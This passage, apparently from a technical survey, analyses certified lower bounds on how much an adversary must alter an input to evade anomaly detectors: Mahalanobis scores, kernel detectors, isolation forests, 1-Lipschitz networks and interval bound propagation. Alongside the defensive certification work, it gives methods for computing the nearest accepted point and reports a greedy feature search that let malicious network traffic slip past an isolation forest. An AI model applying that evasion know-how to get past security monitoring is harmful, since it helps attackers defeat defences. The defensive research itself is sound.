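The local outlier factor, another neighbour-based score, compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its neighbours are. In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) wrote a one-neighbour version of it as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The number of constraints grows with the square of the number of training examples, so they kept only the ten examples nearest to the starting input. This shortcut is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find realistic suggestions for changing a classifier's decision. It would not certify the effort needed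 for evasion, because the program can give the wrong score to an altered input whose true nearest neighbour is outside the ten.

### Equal Mahalanobis scores, unequal effort

The Mahalanobis distance, which appeared earlier as a way to measure a change, is also a common anomaly score:

s(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the normal data and Σ, as before, their covariance matrix. The eigenvalues of Σ are the variances of the data along its principal directions. One unit of ℓ2 movement along a direction with variance λ has a Mahalanobis length of 1/√λ, and this is greatest where the variance is smallest. The Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is therefore 1/√λmin, where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue, and the general rule becomes

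minimal evasion cost of x ≥ √λmin × (s(x) − t)

Consider two uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25, so that their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. Let the threshold be 3. If the normal data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, this flags about 1.1% of them. The acceptance region is an ellipse that extends 6 from the centre along the first feature and 1.5 along the second. Three flagged inputs compare as follows:

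| Input | Score | Floor from the general rule | Exact ℓ2 cost | Nearest accepted point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 | (6, 0) |
| (6, 2) | 5 | 1 | 1.47 | (5.35, 0.68) |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1.5) |

All three inputs have the same score and are equally improbable under a bell curve, yet the first needs four times as much change as the third. The rule gives 1 for each because it assumes that the adversary can always move in the direction where the score falls fastest. At (0, 2.5), that direction leads straight to the ellipse. At (10, 0), the second feature is already at its mean, so changing it cannot lower the score.

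An operator who ranks alerts by score therefore can't tell from the ranking which ones an adversary could most easily have avoided. All three inputs are exactly 2 from the acceptance region in Mahalanobis length, but that length may not reflect the money or labour the adversary would need.

The rule's error is limited because moving x straight towards the mean until the score reaches t takes a distance of at most √λmax × (s(x) − t), where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. The shortest distance needed to evade the detector is therefore between √λmin and √λmax times the margin, or between 1 and 4 in the example. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation narrows this range but doesn't close it when the features are correlated. For the two features with a correlation of 0.9 described earlier, the upper end is still about 4.4 times the lower.

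With hundreds of features, some combination of them often barely varies in normal data. If λmin is 0.0001, a margin of 2 gives a lower bound of only 0.02, even for an input that is abnormal in very different directions. There is little reason to use this bound, because a one-dimensional search gives the exact size of the smallest change that evades detection. If uᵢ is the coordinate of x − μ along the i-th principal direction and λᵢ is the variance in that direction, the nearest accepted point has coordinates λᵢuᵢ/(λᵢ + ν), where ν is the positive number that brings the score down to exactly t. Increasing ν always lowers the score, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. For (6, 2), ν is about 0.486.

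Evasion takes even more effort when the adversary can't alter some features. If the adversary can change only the first feature in the example, the point (0, 2.5), which was the easiest input to disguise, can't be disguised at all, because every accepted point has a second coordinate of at most 1.5.

### Kernel detectors

A kernel detector measures how similar x is to each stored example z with a function such as exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), which is 1 when x equals z and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The positive number γ sets how fast it falls. The detector sums these similarities with non-negative weights and flags x when the total f(x) is below some level ρ. In kernel density estimation, all examples have the same weight. A one-class support vector machine chooses the weights by solving an optimisation problem, and examples with zero weight don't affect the total. In the earlier notation, the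 score is −f(x) and the threshold is −ρ.

At distance r from an example, the similarity changes at a rate of 2γr·exp(−γr²). This rate is greatest at r = 1/√(2γ), where it equals √(2γ/e). The slope of a weighted sum can't exceed the weighted sum of the slopes, so √(2γ/e) times the total weight is a Lipschitz constant for the score. *Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2018) describes a form of the one-class support vector machine in which the total weight is 1, though the paper's theorem deals with distorted training data, not evasion. Some software scales the weights to a different total, but ρ scales with them, so the floor stays the same.

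This bound is very weak for inputs that are far from normal, because the similarity can't fall below 0 and so the margin never exceeds ρ. A detector with a single stored example of weight 1, γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 accepts everything within about 1.18 of that example. An input at distance 10 must therefore move 8.82 to evade detection, but the bound is only 0.5/0.607, or 0.82, the same as for an input at distance 1,000.

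Two other calculations give much tighter bounds. The local version of the rule gives about 7.29, because the score is almost flat until the adversary gets close to the example. The second calculation uses distances instead of slopes. Let W be the total weight. If every stored example is at least a distance d from x′, then f(x′) is at most W·exp(−γd²). The detector accepts x′ only if f(x′) is at least ρ, so some example must lie within √(ln(W/ρ)/γ) of x′. The adversary must therefore move at least the distance from x to its nearest stored example, minus √(ln(W/ρ)/γ). In the one-example case, this gives the exact value, 8.82.

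Even this bound can be loose when there are many examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with equal weights that sum to 1, with γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01. The bound then subtracts about 3.03 from the distance to the nearest example, so for an input 5 away from every example, the lower bound is 1.97. The general rule gives at most 0.016. But each example contributes at most 0.001 to the total, so the adversary has to get close to at least ten of them, and the distance the adversary must move may be well above 1.97.

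Hein and Andriushchenko bounded the local slope of kernel classifiers that use the same similarity function. Their formula bounds each pair of training examples' contribution separately, as if all pairs could reach their worst values at the same point. They call the result "not very tight" and expect that better bounds are possible. On handwritten digit images, the kernel classifiers' guarantees were weaker than those of small neural networks, which they attribute mostly to the loose bound. The pairwise calculation was also so slow that they ran it only for the best parameter settings.

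### Isolation forests

An isolation forest consists of trees that split the training data at random, one feature at a time. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone after a few splits. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) gives the standard score as 2 to the power −h/c, where h is the average number of splits on the input's path through the trees and c depends on the number of samples used to build each tree. With 256 samples, c is about 10.24, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 flags any input whose average path is shorter than about 7.55 splits.

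The score is constant between splits and jumps when an input crosses one, so an arbitrarily small step can change it by a fixed amount. The score therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and dividing the margin by the slope gives no positive lower bound on the effort needed to evade the detector. That effort can still be large, but finding it requires a search.

For a single tree, the minimal evasion cost is quick to compute. Each leaf, or end point of the tree, corresponds to a box that limits some features to a range. If x is (6, 8) and an accepting leaf covers 0 to 4 in the first feature and 0 to 5 in the second, the gaps are 2 and 3, so the distance to the box is 5 in ℓ1, 3.61 in ℓ2 and 3 in ℓ∞. The minimal evasion cost is the smallest such distance over all accepting leaves. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) uses the same method for tree classifiers, with a running time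 proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) shows that exact verification of a single tree takes linear time.

A forest is much harder to verify than a single tree, because the altered input has to land in a suitable leaf of every tree at once. Verification is NP-complete for ordinary ensembles of classification trees, so no known method is fast in every case. That result doesn't establish how hard verification is for isolation forests, where the value of a leaf depends on its depth. But an isolation forest adds up depths across its trees in the same way that a classifier adds up votes, so a program that verifies tree classifiers can also verify isolation forests if it accepts depths in place of votes.

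Treating the trees separately gives a crude lower bound that is easy to compute. For a budget ε, we take the deepest leaf within ε of x in each tree and average the depths. If the average is too small for acceptance, no evasion within ε exists. A large enough average does not guarantee that evasion is possible, because the leaves may not overlap. For example, if x is 8 and acceptance requires a value between 4 and 6 in one tree and between 1 and 3 in another, a budget of 5 is enough to reach either range, so the crude lower bound is 5. But no value lies in both ranges, so evasion is impossible. For large classification forests, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* gives an algorithm that accounts for how the leaves' regions overlap and produces tighter lower bounds.

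Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, find the exact minimum change to an input. They cut each feature's range at every split value the trees use for that feature. Inputs that share an interval for every feature take the same path through every tree, so the program only has to choose one interval per feature. Each choice adds the distance from the original value to the nearest edge of the chosen interval. A solver then looks for the combination with the smallest total distance that meets all the conditions.

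Their purpose is to tell people how to change an automated decision, such as the smallest change that would get a loan application approved. The altered application must satisfy a classifier, and an isolation forest must also accept it, so that the advice is realistic. If the classifier's condition is dropped and the starting input is one the forest flags, the program computes exactly the smallest change that evades the forest. The reported times are for the combined problem, with 100 trees in each model. The median time to a proven minimum ranged from about 9 to 43 seconds across ten data sets, compared with 26 to 132 seconds for an older integer program on the same tasks. Both methods also produce a lower bound while they run, so a defender who stops the solver early still has a valid bound.

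Parmentier and Vidal (2021) introduced that older program, and the idea of adding an isolation forest to it, in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*. Their formulation accepts a point when the average depth of the chosen leaves reaches a set value. Forel and colleagues, following a widely used implementation, add an allowance to the depth of any leaf that still holds several training samples. If the detector in use includes this allowance, the program must include it too, or it will certify a slightly different detector.

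On credit card default data, Parmentier and Vidal found that requiring a change to satisfy the isolation forest as well as the classifier increased the size of the smallest suitable change from 0.03 to 0.56. On online news popularity data, it stayed at 0.01 because the forest already accepted every change that satisfied the classifier. These numbers are upper bounds on the change needed to satisfy the forest alone from those starting points, because adding the classifier's condition can't reduce the size of the smallest change. They are not lower bounds, because some of the starting inputs may have needed no change to satisfy the forest.

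The same experiments show that a simple search can greatly overstate the effort for tree-based models. A heuristic that adjusts features to reach favourable leaves found changes that were on average 1.4 to 31.7 times as large as the true minimum, depending on the data set, and it failed to find any on two of the eight data sets. The tests used random-forest classifiers without an isolation forest, but the heuristic doesn't check combinations of leaves, which would matter for an isolation forest too.

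Retraining a forest can invalidate its certificates even when the data stay the same, because training is random. Forel and colleagues computed minimal changes for one random-forest classifier and tried them on another trained on identical data. On most data sets, fewer than half of the changes still worked. These were classifiers, but isolation forests also rely on random splits.

Measurements on network traffic suggest that evading some isolation forests often takes no effort. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained a forest of 200 trees on normal traffic only, with a threshold set for 1% false alarms. The forest flagged 10.5% of malicious connections, averaged over six kinds of attack. It caught 61% of port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services, but less than 2% of each other kind, even though its average AUROC was 0.88.

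Zaro then let an adversary change 42 features that a sender can influence, such as packet sizes and timing. The search altered one feature at a time and kept each change that lowered the score. With a budget large enough to multiply a typical feature by about five, detection fell from 10.5% to 0.5%.

The same study computed exact certificates for a random forest and a boosted tree ensemble, both trained on labelled examples of the attacks. An integer program proved that, at the same large budget, at least 98.8% of the tested attack connections stayed flagged by the random forest and at least 99.3% by the boosted ensemble. Zaro suspects, but has not checked, that these models rely heavily on features the sender can't control, such as the server's replies. When Zaro left one kind of attack out of the training data and tested on it, average detection fell to 76.2% for the random forest and 40.2%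 for the boosted ensemble, before any attempt at evasion.

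## Neural detectors with a limited rate of change

Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant also gives a lower bound for a neural network, if the constant is known. It isn't known for an ordinary network, so some researchers build networks whose constant cannot exceed 1.

### Why an ordinary network gives no useful floor

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a simple non-linear function, called an activation. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of such a chain is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes.

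Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a distance gives an easy upper bound on the network's rate of change. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the bound is 1,024, and a margin of 5 guarantees only that evasion requires a change of at least about 0.005. The true maximum rate of change may be far smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, and the activations flatten parts of the function. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, note that the gap between the bound and the true value can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

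One could instead estimate the Lipschitz constant by measuring the slope at every training example and taking the largest. Finlay and colleagues warn that this can grossly underestimate the constant, because the network may be steeper elsewhere. Dividing by too small a constant gives a number too high to be a lower bound.

Béthune, Novello and colleagues measured such slopes in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They trained a conventional network to separate normal points from artificial anomalies on five two-dimensional data sets, scaled so that each feature had a standard deviation of 1. The largest slope at a training example ranged from 27 to 1,421 across the data sets. Each network's true Lipschitz constant is at least as large as its largest measured slope. With a constant of 1,421, a margin of 1 guarantees that evasion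 requires a change of at least 0.0007.

A large constant does not by itself weaken the bound, because multiplying a score by 100 multiplies both the constant and the margins by 100. The conventional network's outputs did grow beyond 1,000. The bound becomes weak when the slope is uneven, since a single constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope.

### Fixing the constant at 1

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so if no layer can increase the distance between two points, neither can the whole network. Béthune and colleagues build their detector, OCSDF (One Class Signed Distance Function), from such layers.

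The weight matrices are orthogonal, so they act like rotations or reflections and leave every length unchanged. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix, which the Björck algorithm converts into an orthogonal one before the network uses it.

The activation is GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups. It turns (3, −1) into (−1, 3), while the common ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero and gives (3, 0). Neither activation can increase the distance between two inputs, but ReLU's output no longer responds to small changes in the −1. Over many layers, this can reduce the slope of the score to far below 1. GroupSort does not reduce the slope because it only rearranges the numbers.

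With the constant fixed at 1 in ℓ2, the certified lower bound for a flagged input x is its margin, s(x) − t. The detector already computes the score, so the certificate takes no extra work. Limiting the slope is not enough to make a good detector, because a score that is the same everywhere also meets the limit, and all its margins are zero. The lower bounds are high only if the score rises at a rate close to 1 as inputs move away from the normal data.

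### Learning the distance to the edge of the normal data

One function with this property is the signed distance to the edge of the region that normal data occupy. It is positive inside the region, zero at the edge and negative outside, and its slope is 1 almost everywhere. OCSDF trains a network f to approximate this distance and uses −f as the anomaly score.

Training the network requires anomalies, but one-class training data contains none, so OCSDF generates its own. It draws points uniformly from a large box around the data. For images, the box contains every possible image, and for tabular data, each side is ten times the standard deviation of that feature. In high dimensions, a random point almost never lands among the normal data, so these points can safely be labeled as anomalies, but most are too far from the normal data to show where its edge is.

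OCSDF therefore moves each point towards the edge that the current network predicts. The slope of f at the point gives the direction, and the value of f divided by the size of the slope estimates the distance to the edge. The method moves each point a random fraction of that distance, in 4 to 32 small steps depending on the data, so the points are spread along the way. The network then trains on the new points, the predicted edge shifts, and the process repeats. For a perfectly fitted network, the limit on the slope prevents points from overshooting into the normal region.

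The training loss for each point is the hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss:

loss = λ · max(0, m − y·f(x)) − y·f(x)

Here y is 1 for a normal example and −1 for an artificial anomaly, m is a small margin chosen in advance, and λ is a positive weight. The term with the maximum is the hinge, which penalizes any point whose output is not at least m on the correct side of zero. The other term keeps falling as the outputs for normal examples rise and those for anomalies drop. A conventional network can lower this term without limit, so training diverges. If a network's slope is at most 1, its outputs for two points can differ by no more than the distance between the points, so the best it can do is change at a rate of exactly 1.

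Suppose the normal data fill the interval from −1 to 1, m is 0.1, and the artificial anomalies fill everything below −1.2 and above 1.2. The hinge requires an output of at least 0.1 at x = 1 and at most −0.1 at x = 1.2. These points are 0.2 apart, so the outputs must equal those values. The rest of the loss then pushes the output up to 1.1 at the centre and down to −1.9 at x = 3. If the detector accepts outputs of 0.1 or more, the input 3 has a margin of 2, which equals its distance from the normal data.

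Béthune and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest possible loss equals the signed distance plus m, both on the normal data and on the artificial anomalies. The theorem assumes that the anomalies fill all the space in the box that is at least 2m from the normal data, and that training finds the best network. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, but the certificates need only the limit on the slope, so a badly trained network still has valid lower bounds. Those bounds are smaller, or they apply to a detector that flags the wrong inputs.

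On image data, the average slope was hard to raise above 0.3, well short of 1. Image networks use convolutions, layers that apply the same small set of weights at every position, and these are harder to make orthogonal than ordinary weight matrices. If the slope stays near 0.3 along the adversary's path, evasion requires a change of about three times the certified floor.

### Deriving the guaranteed AUROC

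The limit on the slope also gives a guaranteed AUROC without interval methods. An adversary who may change an anomaly by ε can lower its score by at most ε. The anomaly therefore outranks a normal input if its original score was more than ε higher, and the share of anomaly-normal pairs with such a gap is a guaranteed AUROC. If the adversary can also change the normal input by ε, the normal input's score can rise by up to ε, so the gap has to exceed 2ε.

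If two normal inputs have scores 0 and 1 and two anomalies have scores 1.5 and 3, all four normal-anomaly pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. The score gaps are 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3. With a budget of ε = 0.8, three gaps exceed ε and two exceed 2ε. The guaranteed AUROC is 0.75 if the adversary alters only anomalies and 0.5 if it alters both normal inputs and anomalies.

The same argument can be written as an integral over f, which is higher for more normal inputs. Let F₀(t) be the share of anomalies whose f is at most t, and let p₁ be the probability density of f among normal inputs. Without an attack, the AUROC is ∫F₀(t)p₁(t)dt. The guarantees are:

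- ∫F₀(t)p₁(t + ε)dt when the adversary alters only anomalies
- ∫F₀(t)p₁(t + 2ε)dt when the adversary alters both

Béthune and colleagues print the formula with p₁(t − 2ε) instead. That sign moves the scores apart, so the guarantee would never be lower than the AUROC without an attack. In the example, it would stay at 1 for any budget. They repeat the sign in the appendix proof, but they also state there that an attack raises f by at most ε for an anomaly and lowers it by at most ε for a normal input, which leads to p₁(t + 2ε). The published guarantees fall as the budget grows, so the calculations probably used the correct sign.

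A security team usually needs only the version with ε. If the published figures use a shift of 2ε, they also hold at twice the stated budget against an adversary who alters only anomalies.

### Results on images and tables

Béthune and colleagues trained a separate detector on each class of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They tested how well each detector distinguished 1,000 new images of its own class from 9,000 images of the other nine classes. Without an attack, the mean AUROC was 0.955 on MNIST and 0.574 on CIFAR-10.

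They also ran a standard slope-following attack with three random restarts against one trained set of OCSDF detectors and against Deep SVDD, a conventional neural detector that maps normal data close to a single point and scores an input by its distance from that point. The table gives the mean AUROC at four ℓ2 budgets.

| Data and measure | 8/255 | 16/255 | 36/255 | 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
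| MNIST, OCSDF guaranteed | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.784 | 0.575 |
| MNIST, OCSDF attacked | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| MNIST, Deep SVDD attacked | 0.902 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-10, OCSDF guaranteed | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.384 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-10, OCSDF attacked | 0.590 | 0.582 | 0.567 | 0.539 |
| CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD attacked | 0.544 | 0.465 | 0.284 | 0.092 |

The guarantees are averages over ten runs, while the OCSDF attack figures come from one run. This is probably why OCSDF appears to do slightly better on CIFAR-10 under the weakest attack than with no attack.

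These budgets are small. An ℓ2 change of 72/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by about 1.3 of its 255 steps. On MNIST the guaranteed AUROC at that budget is barely above chance, but the attacks lowered the AUROC only to 0.898. The true worst case lies between the two figures. The shallow slopes suggest that the guarantee is loose, though a stronger attack might lower the AUROC further. Béthune and colleagues argue that different attacks on such a network tend to find the same changes, so trying more of them would make little difference.

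The mean also hides large differences between digits. At 72/255, the guaranteed AUROC is 0.962 for detectors trained on zeros or on ones, but 0.141 for the detector trained on twos.

On CIFAR-10, OCSDF's AUROC is only slightly better than guessing before any attack, and its guaranteed AUROC drops below 0.5 at 16/255. In earlier published results, Deep SVDD and the one-class support vector machine both reached 0.648 without an attack. OCSDF holds up much better than Deep SVDD under attack, though the difference is modest on MNIST.

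On larger photographs, a detector trained on cats, with dogs as the anomalies, had an AUROC barely above 0.55. Béthune and colleagues attribute the low score to the known weakness of straight-line distance between pixel values.

Distance is often more meaningful in tables of numbers. On 19 standard tabular data sets, OCSDF had an average rank of 7.1 among 15 methods by AUROC. Isolation forests had the best average rank, 4.5, and Deep SVDD averaged 11.2. OCSDF came second on two of the data sets and last on one, a speech data set with 400 features. On a large set of web traffic records, its mean AUROC was 0.675, with a standard deviation of 0.37 between runs, while an isolation forest scored 0.9996. These rankings slightly overstate OCSDF's performance, because they use its best result from four settings of m on each data set. Béthune and colleagues report no guaranteed AUROC for the tabular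 data.

They also don't report miss rates at a fixed threshold t, although counting the anomalies whose score exceeds t + ε would bound the miss rate under attack.

### Refusing every altered input within a budget

A limited slope can also protect an image classifier from inputs that an adversary has altered to change its answer. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that refuses suspicious inputs, which then go to a fallback such as a human reviewer.

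A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest. Call the gap between the highest score and the second highest the lead. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a photograph x as a cat, and a change δ turns it into x′, which the classifier labels as a dog. At x, the cat score exceeds the dog score by at least the lead at x. At x′, the dog score exceeds the cat score by at least the lead at x′. The difference between the two scores has therefore changed by at least the sum of the two leads. If the list of class scores has Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2, the difference between any two of them changes by at most √2·L per unit of distance, so

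lead at x + lead at x′ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

The detector receives only x′, but the lead at x can't be negative, so if the size of δ is at most ε, the lead at x′ is at most √2·L·ε. A detector that refuses every input with a lead that small will refuse every label-changing alteration of size at most ε, whatever method the adversary used. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, it refuses any input whose lead is about 0.42 or less. To change the label and get past the detector, the adversary must alter the input by more than ε, so ε is a certified lower bound on the effort.

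The price is false alarms, because the detector also refuses normal images on which the classifier is unsure. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a classifier whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by construction:

| ℓ2 budget | Altered inputs refused | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

At a budget of 0.3, which is about 1.4 brightness steps per colour value when spread evenly, the operator must reject almost a third of ordinary images. The paper's discussion gives a rate of 35–41% for the fully certified detector at a budget of 0.5, but its results table lists those figures for two approximate detectors that lack the full guarantee.

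Zhang and colleagues compare the rule with a second one that refuses any input whose certified radius is below ε. On SortNet, the second rule had false alarm rates of 22%, 59%, 86% and 100% at the same budgets. But the paper's formula for the certified radius is the lead divided by √2·L, which makes the two rules identical. The first rule's lower false alarm rates therefore can't come from the new inequality alone, and must reflect how the comparison calculated its radii or some other difference in the set-up.

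The approximate detectors are for ordinary pretrained classifiers, where L is unknown. The simpler one runs its own attack on each incoming input, searching within the budget for a point with a different label. It estimates a local slope from that point and compares that slope with the leads. Because the search stays within the budget, the published rule reduces algebraically to refusing the input if the search changes its label. This makes sense because the original of an altered input is always within ε and has a different label. A perfect search would always find such a point, but the real one takes ten steps and can miss. The other detector also uses a nearby point where the classifier is more confident, and its false alarm rates are similar.

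On a conventional CIFAR-10 classifier, both detectors refused every altered input made with one standard attack, but their false alarm rates were about 30% at a budget of 0.1 and 93% at 0.5. They did better on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With one ImageNet classifier, the second detector refused every altered input at a budget of 0.1, with a false alarm rate of 3.6%. An attack designed to give altered inputs the largest possible lead changed the label and got past the simpler detector in up to 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet, and past the other in up to 0.9%. It never succeeded on CIFAR-10.

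Zhang and colleagues describe 62–83% of the altered CIFAR-10 inputs as both refused and formally certified. For the simpler detector, this certificate requires the search to find a point where the classifier rejects the current label at least as strongly as it does at the original input, which only an experimenter who has the original can check. The condition also covers only inputs that the detector refuses anyway, so it gives no lower bound on the effort needed to find one it accepts.

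Training the classifier on attacked images made its leads larger. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, this cut the second detector's false alarm rate from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still rejected at least 99% of altered inputs.

### How far 1-Lipschitz networks have scaled

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of work on networks with a built-in limit on their slope. Most of that work concerns classifiers, whose main weakness was for a long time poor performance on large datasets such as ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) trained such classifiers with about a billion parameters, compared with 2.1 million in OCSDF's image networks. On ImageNet, the share of images they provably classify correctly was 8% higher than in earlier work at an ℓ2 budget of 1, and 3% higher at 36/255. Performance kept improving with depth and width, and training ran about as fast as it had for smaller models.

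Depth has been one obstacle to useful bounds. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, studied two standard kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer and showed that the output of a deep network built from them shrinks towards zero at the start of training. Changing the spread of the random starting weights doesn't prevent this. An output that hardly varies has small margins, so training has to undo the shrinkage before the lower bounds are useful.

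The choice of activation can also limit what a network can learn. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) found that 1-Lipschitz networks with several common activations, including the pair-sorting version of GroupSort, could not fit a simple function shaped like the letter N. A new activation with that shape solved the problem. The paper also reports that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it, which may be why larger models help.

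Some recent work tunes the limit. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends the method to networks that label every pixel of an image, and adjusts the temperature, a setting in the training loss, to trade accuracy for robustness. *LiST* shows that dividing the outputs by the temperature is the same as changing the Lipschitz constant. A designer can therefore allow a steeper function, which gives fewer errors but smaller certified radii.

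Larger networks might bring OCSDF's slopes on images closer to 1 and so tighten its guarantees. They would help less with the cats and dogs, where the problem is pixel distance itself. The billion-parameter classifiers avoid it by learning from labelled examples of every class, which a detector trained only on normal data doesn't have.

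## Bounds computed layer by layer

Fixing the slope of a whole network in advance restricts how designers can build it. Another approach takes a finished network and one flagged input, and computes the lowest score the input could get if it changed by at most ε. If that score is still above the threshold, no such change evades the detector.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to do this. It starts with the range of values within ε of each feature's value, then works out the range of every quantity in the network in turn. The starting ranges cover exactly the inputs that an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows, so the method gives ℓ∞ floors.

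### Passing a range through a network

Suppose a unit adds up its incoming values zⱼ, multiplied by weights wⱼ, and adds a constant b. If each zⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the sum is smallest when the values with positive weights are at their lower ends and those with negative weights are at their upper ends:

lower end = b + Σ max(wⱼ, 0)·lⱼ + Σ min(wⱼ, 0)·uⱼ

upper end = b + Σ max(wⱼ, 0)·uⱼ + Σ min(wⱼ, 0)·lⱼ

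*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to use by hand. The centre of the range passes through the layer like an ordinary input, and the layer multiplies the half-width by the absolute values of its weights. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so it only has to be applied to the two ends of the range. The calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

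Take a detector with two features and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). Its score is 2h₁ + h₂, and it flags anything above 1. The input (0.8, 0.2) scores 1.7. For budgets up to 0.25, the ranges are:

| Quantity | Value at the input | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 − ε | 0.8 + ε |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 − ε | 0.2 + ε |
| h₁ | 0.6 | 0.6 − 2ε | 0.6 + 2ε |
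| h₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2ε | 0.5 + 2ε |
| Score | 1.7 | 1.7 − 6ε | 1.7 + 6ε |

The lower end of the score stays above 1 as long as ε is less than 0.7/6, so the method proves a lower bound of about 0.117. A large network has no such formula in ε, but one can test whether the proof succeeds for a given budget and narrow down the largest budget that works by repeatedly halving the search range.

The exact minimum change needed to evade the detector is 0.175 in each feature. As long as both hidden units are positive, the score equals 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, so changing each feature by at most ε can lower it by at most 4ε. The nearest accepted point is (0.625, 0.375).

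The difference arises because the method lets x₂ take two values at once. Minimizing h₁ requires x₂ to be 0.2 + ε, but minimizing h₂ requires it to be 0.2 − ε, and no real input can do both. If the adversary can change only x₁, this conflict disappears and the method gives the exact answer, 0.233. If the adversary can change only x₂, the method still gives 0.233, although evasion is then impossible because raising x₂ lowers h₁ but increases h₂, and the score never falls below 1.1.

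The first layer can at most double an ℓ∞ distance and the second can at most triple it, so the product of these two constants gives the same floor of 0.117 here. Interval bounds are tighter when some units stay at zero. At the input (0.6, −0.4), the score is 2 and h₂ is zero. The product gives a floor of 1/6, or 0.167, while the interval method gives 0.25, which is exact.

Layer-by-layer methods bound each further layer as if its inputs could vary independently, so the error tends to grow with depth. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, note that the ranges become too wide to use on larger models, and instead certify detectors by averaging over random noise.

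### Training against the bound

The ends of each range are computed from the weights by simple arithmetic, so training can adjust the weights to keep the ranges narrow. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) applied this idea to anomaly detection in a method called GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection).

The detector is an image classifier, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to its most likely class. The operator flags images with low confidence. With ten classes, the confidence can't go below 10%. An adversary starts with a foreign image and tries to raise the confidence, so the proof has to put an upper bound on the confidence the adversary can reach.

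For each pair of classes, GOOD computes an upper bound on how far one class's output can exceed the other's within the budget, and these bounds limit the confidence. For example, if no class's output can exceed any other's by more than 1, the confidence with ten classes is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the classifier's classes, a GOOD model's confidence provably stays below 22.7% if the adversary changes each colour value by at most 0.01.

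Training adds a penalty for foreign images to the usual loss for normal ones. If d is the largest of the pairwise bounds for a foreign image, the penalty is log(d²/2 + 1). The logarithm keeps the penalty from dominating the loss early in training, when d can be very large. Training also starts with a tiny budget and raises it gradually, since it may otherwise fail completely.

The foreign images came from a collection of 80 million small web pictures, some of which show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. Training a network to have low confidence on these overlapping images also lowers its confidence on normal ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained versions that apply the worst-case penalty only to the easiest foreign images in each batch, and compute the penalty for the rest on the unaltered images. The table shows the effect for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, with pictures from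 CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, as anomalies.

| Share with the worst-case penalty | Classifier accuracy | AUROC, no attack | Guaranteed AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 0.929 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 40% | 89.5% | 0.896 | 0.248 | 0.382 |
| 80% | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| 100% | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.542 | 0.547 |

Raising the guarantee worsens ordinary detection, and even the highest guarantee is only slightly above chance. The results were much better when the normal images were easier to distinguish from the rest. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the fully penalised model had a guaranteed AUROC above 0.97 with a budget of 0.03 on all four sets of anomalies, none of which had been used in its training.

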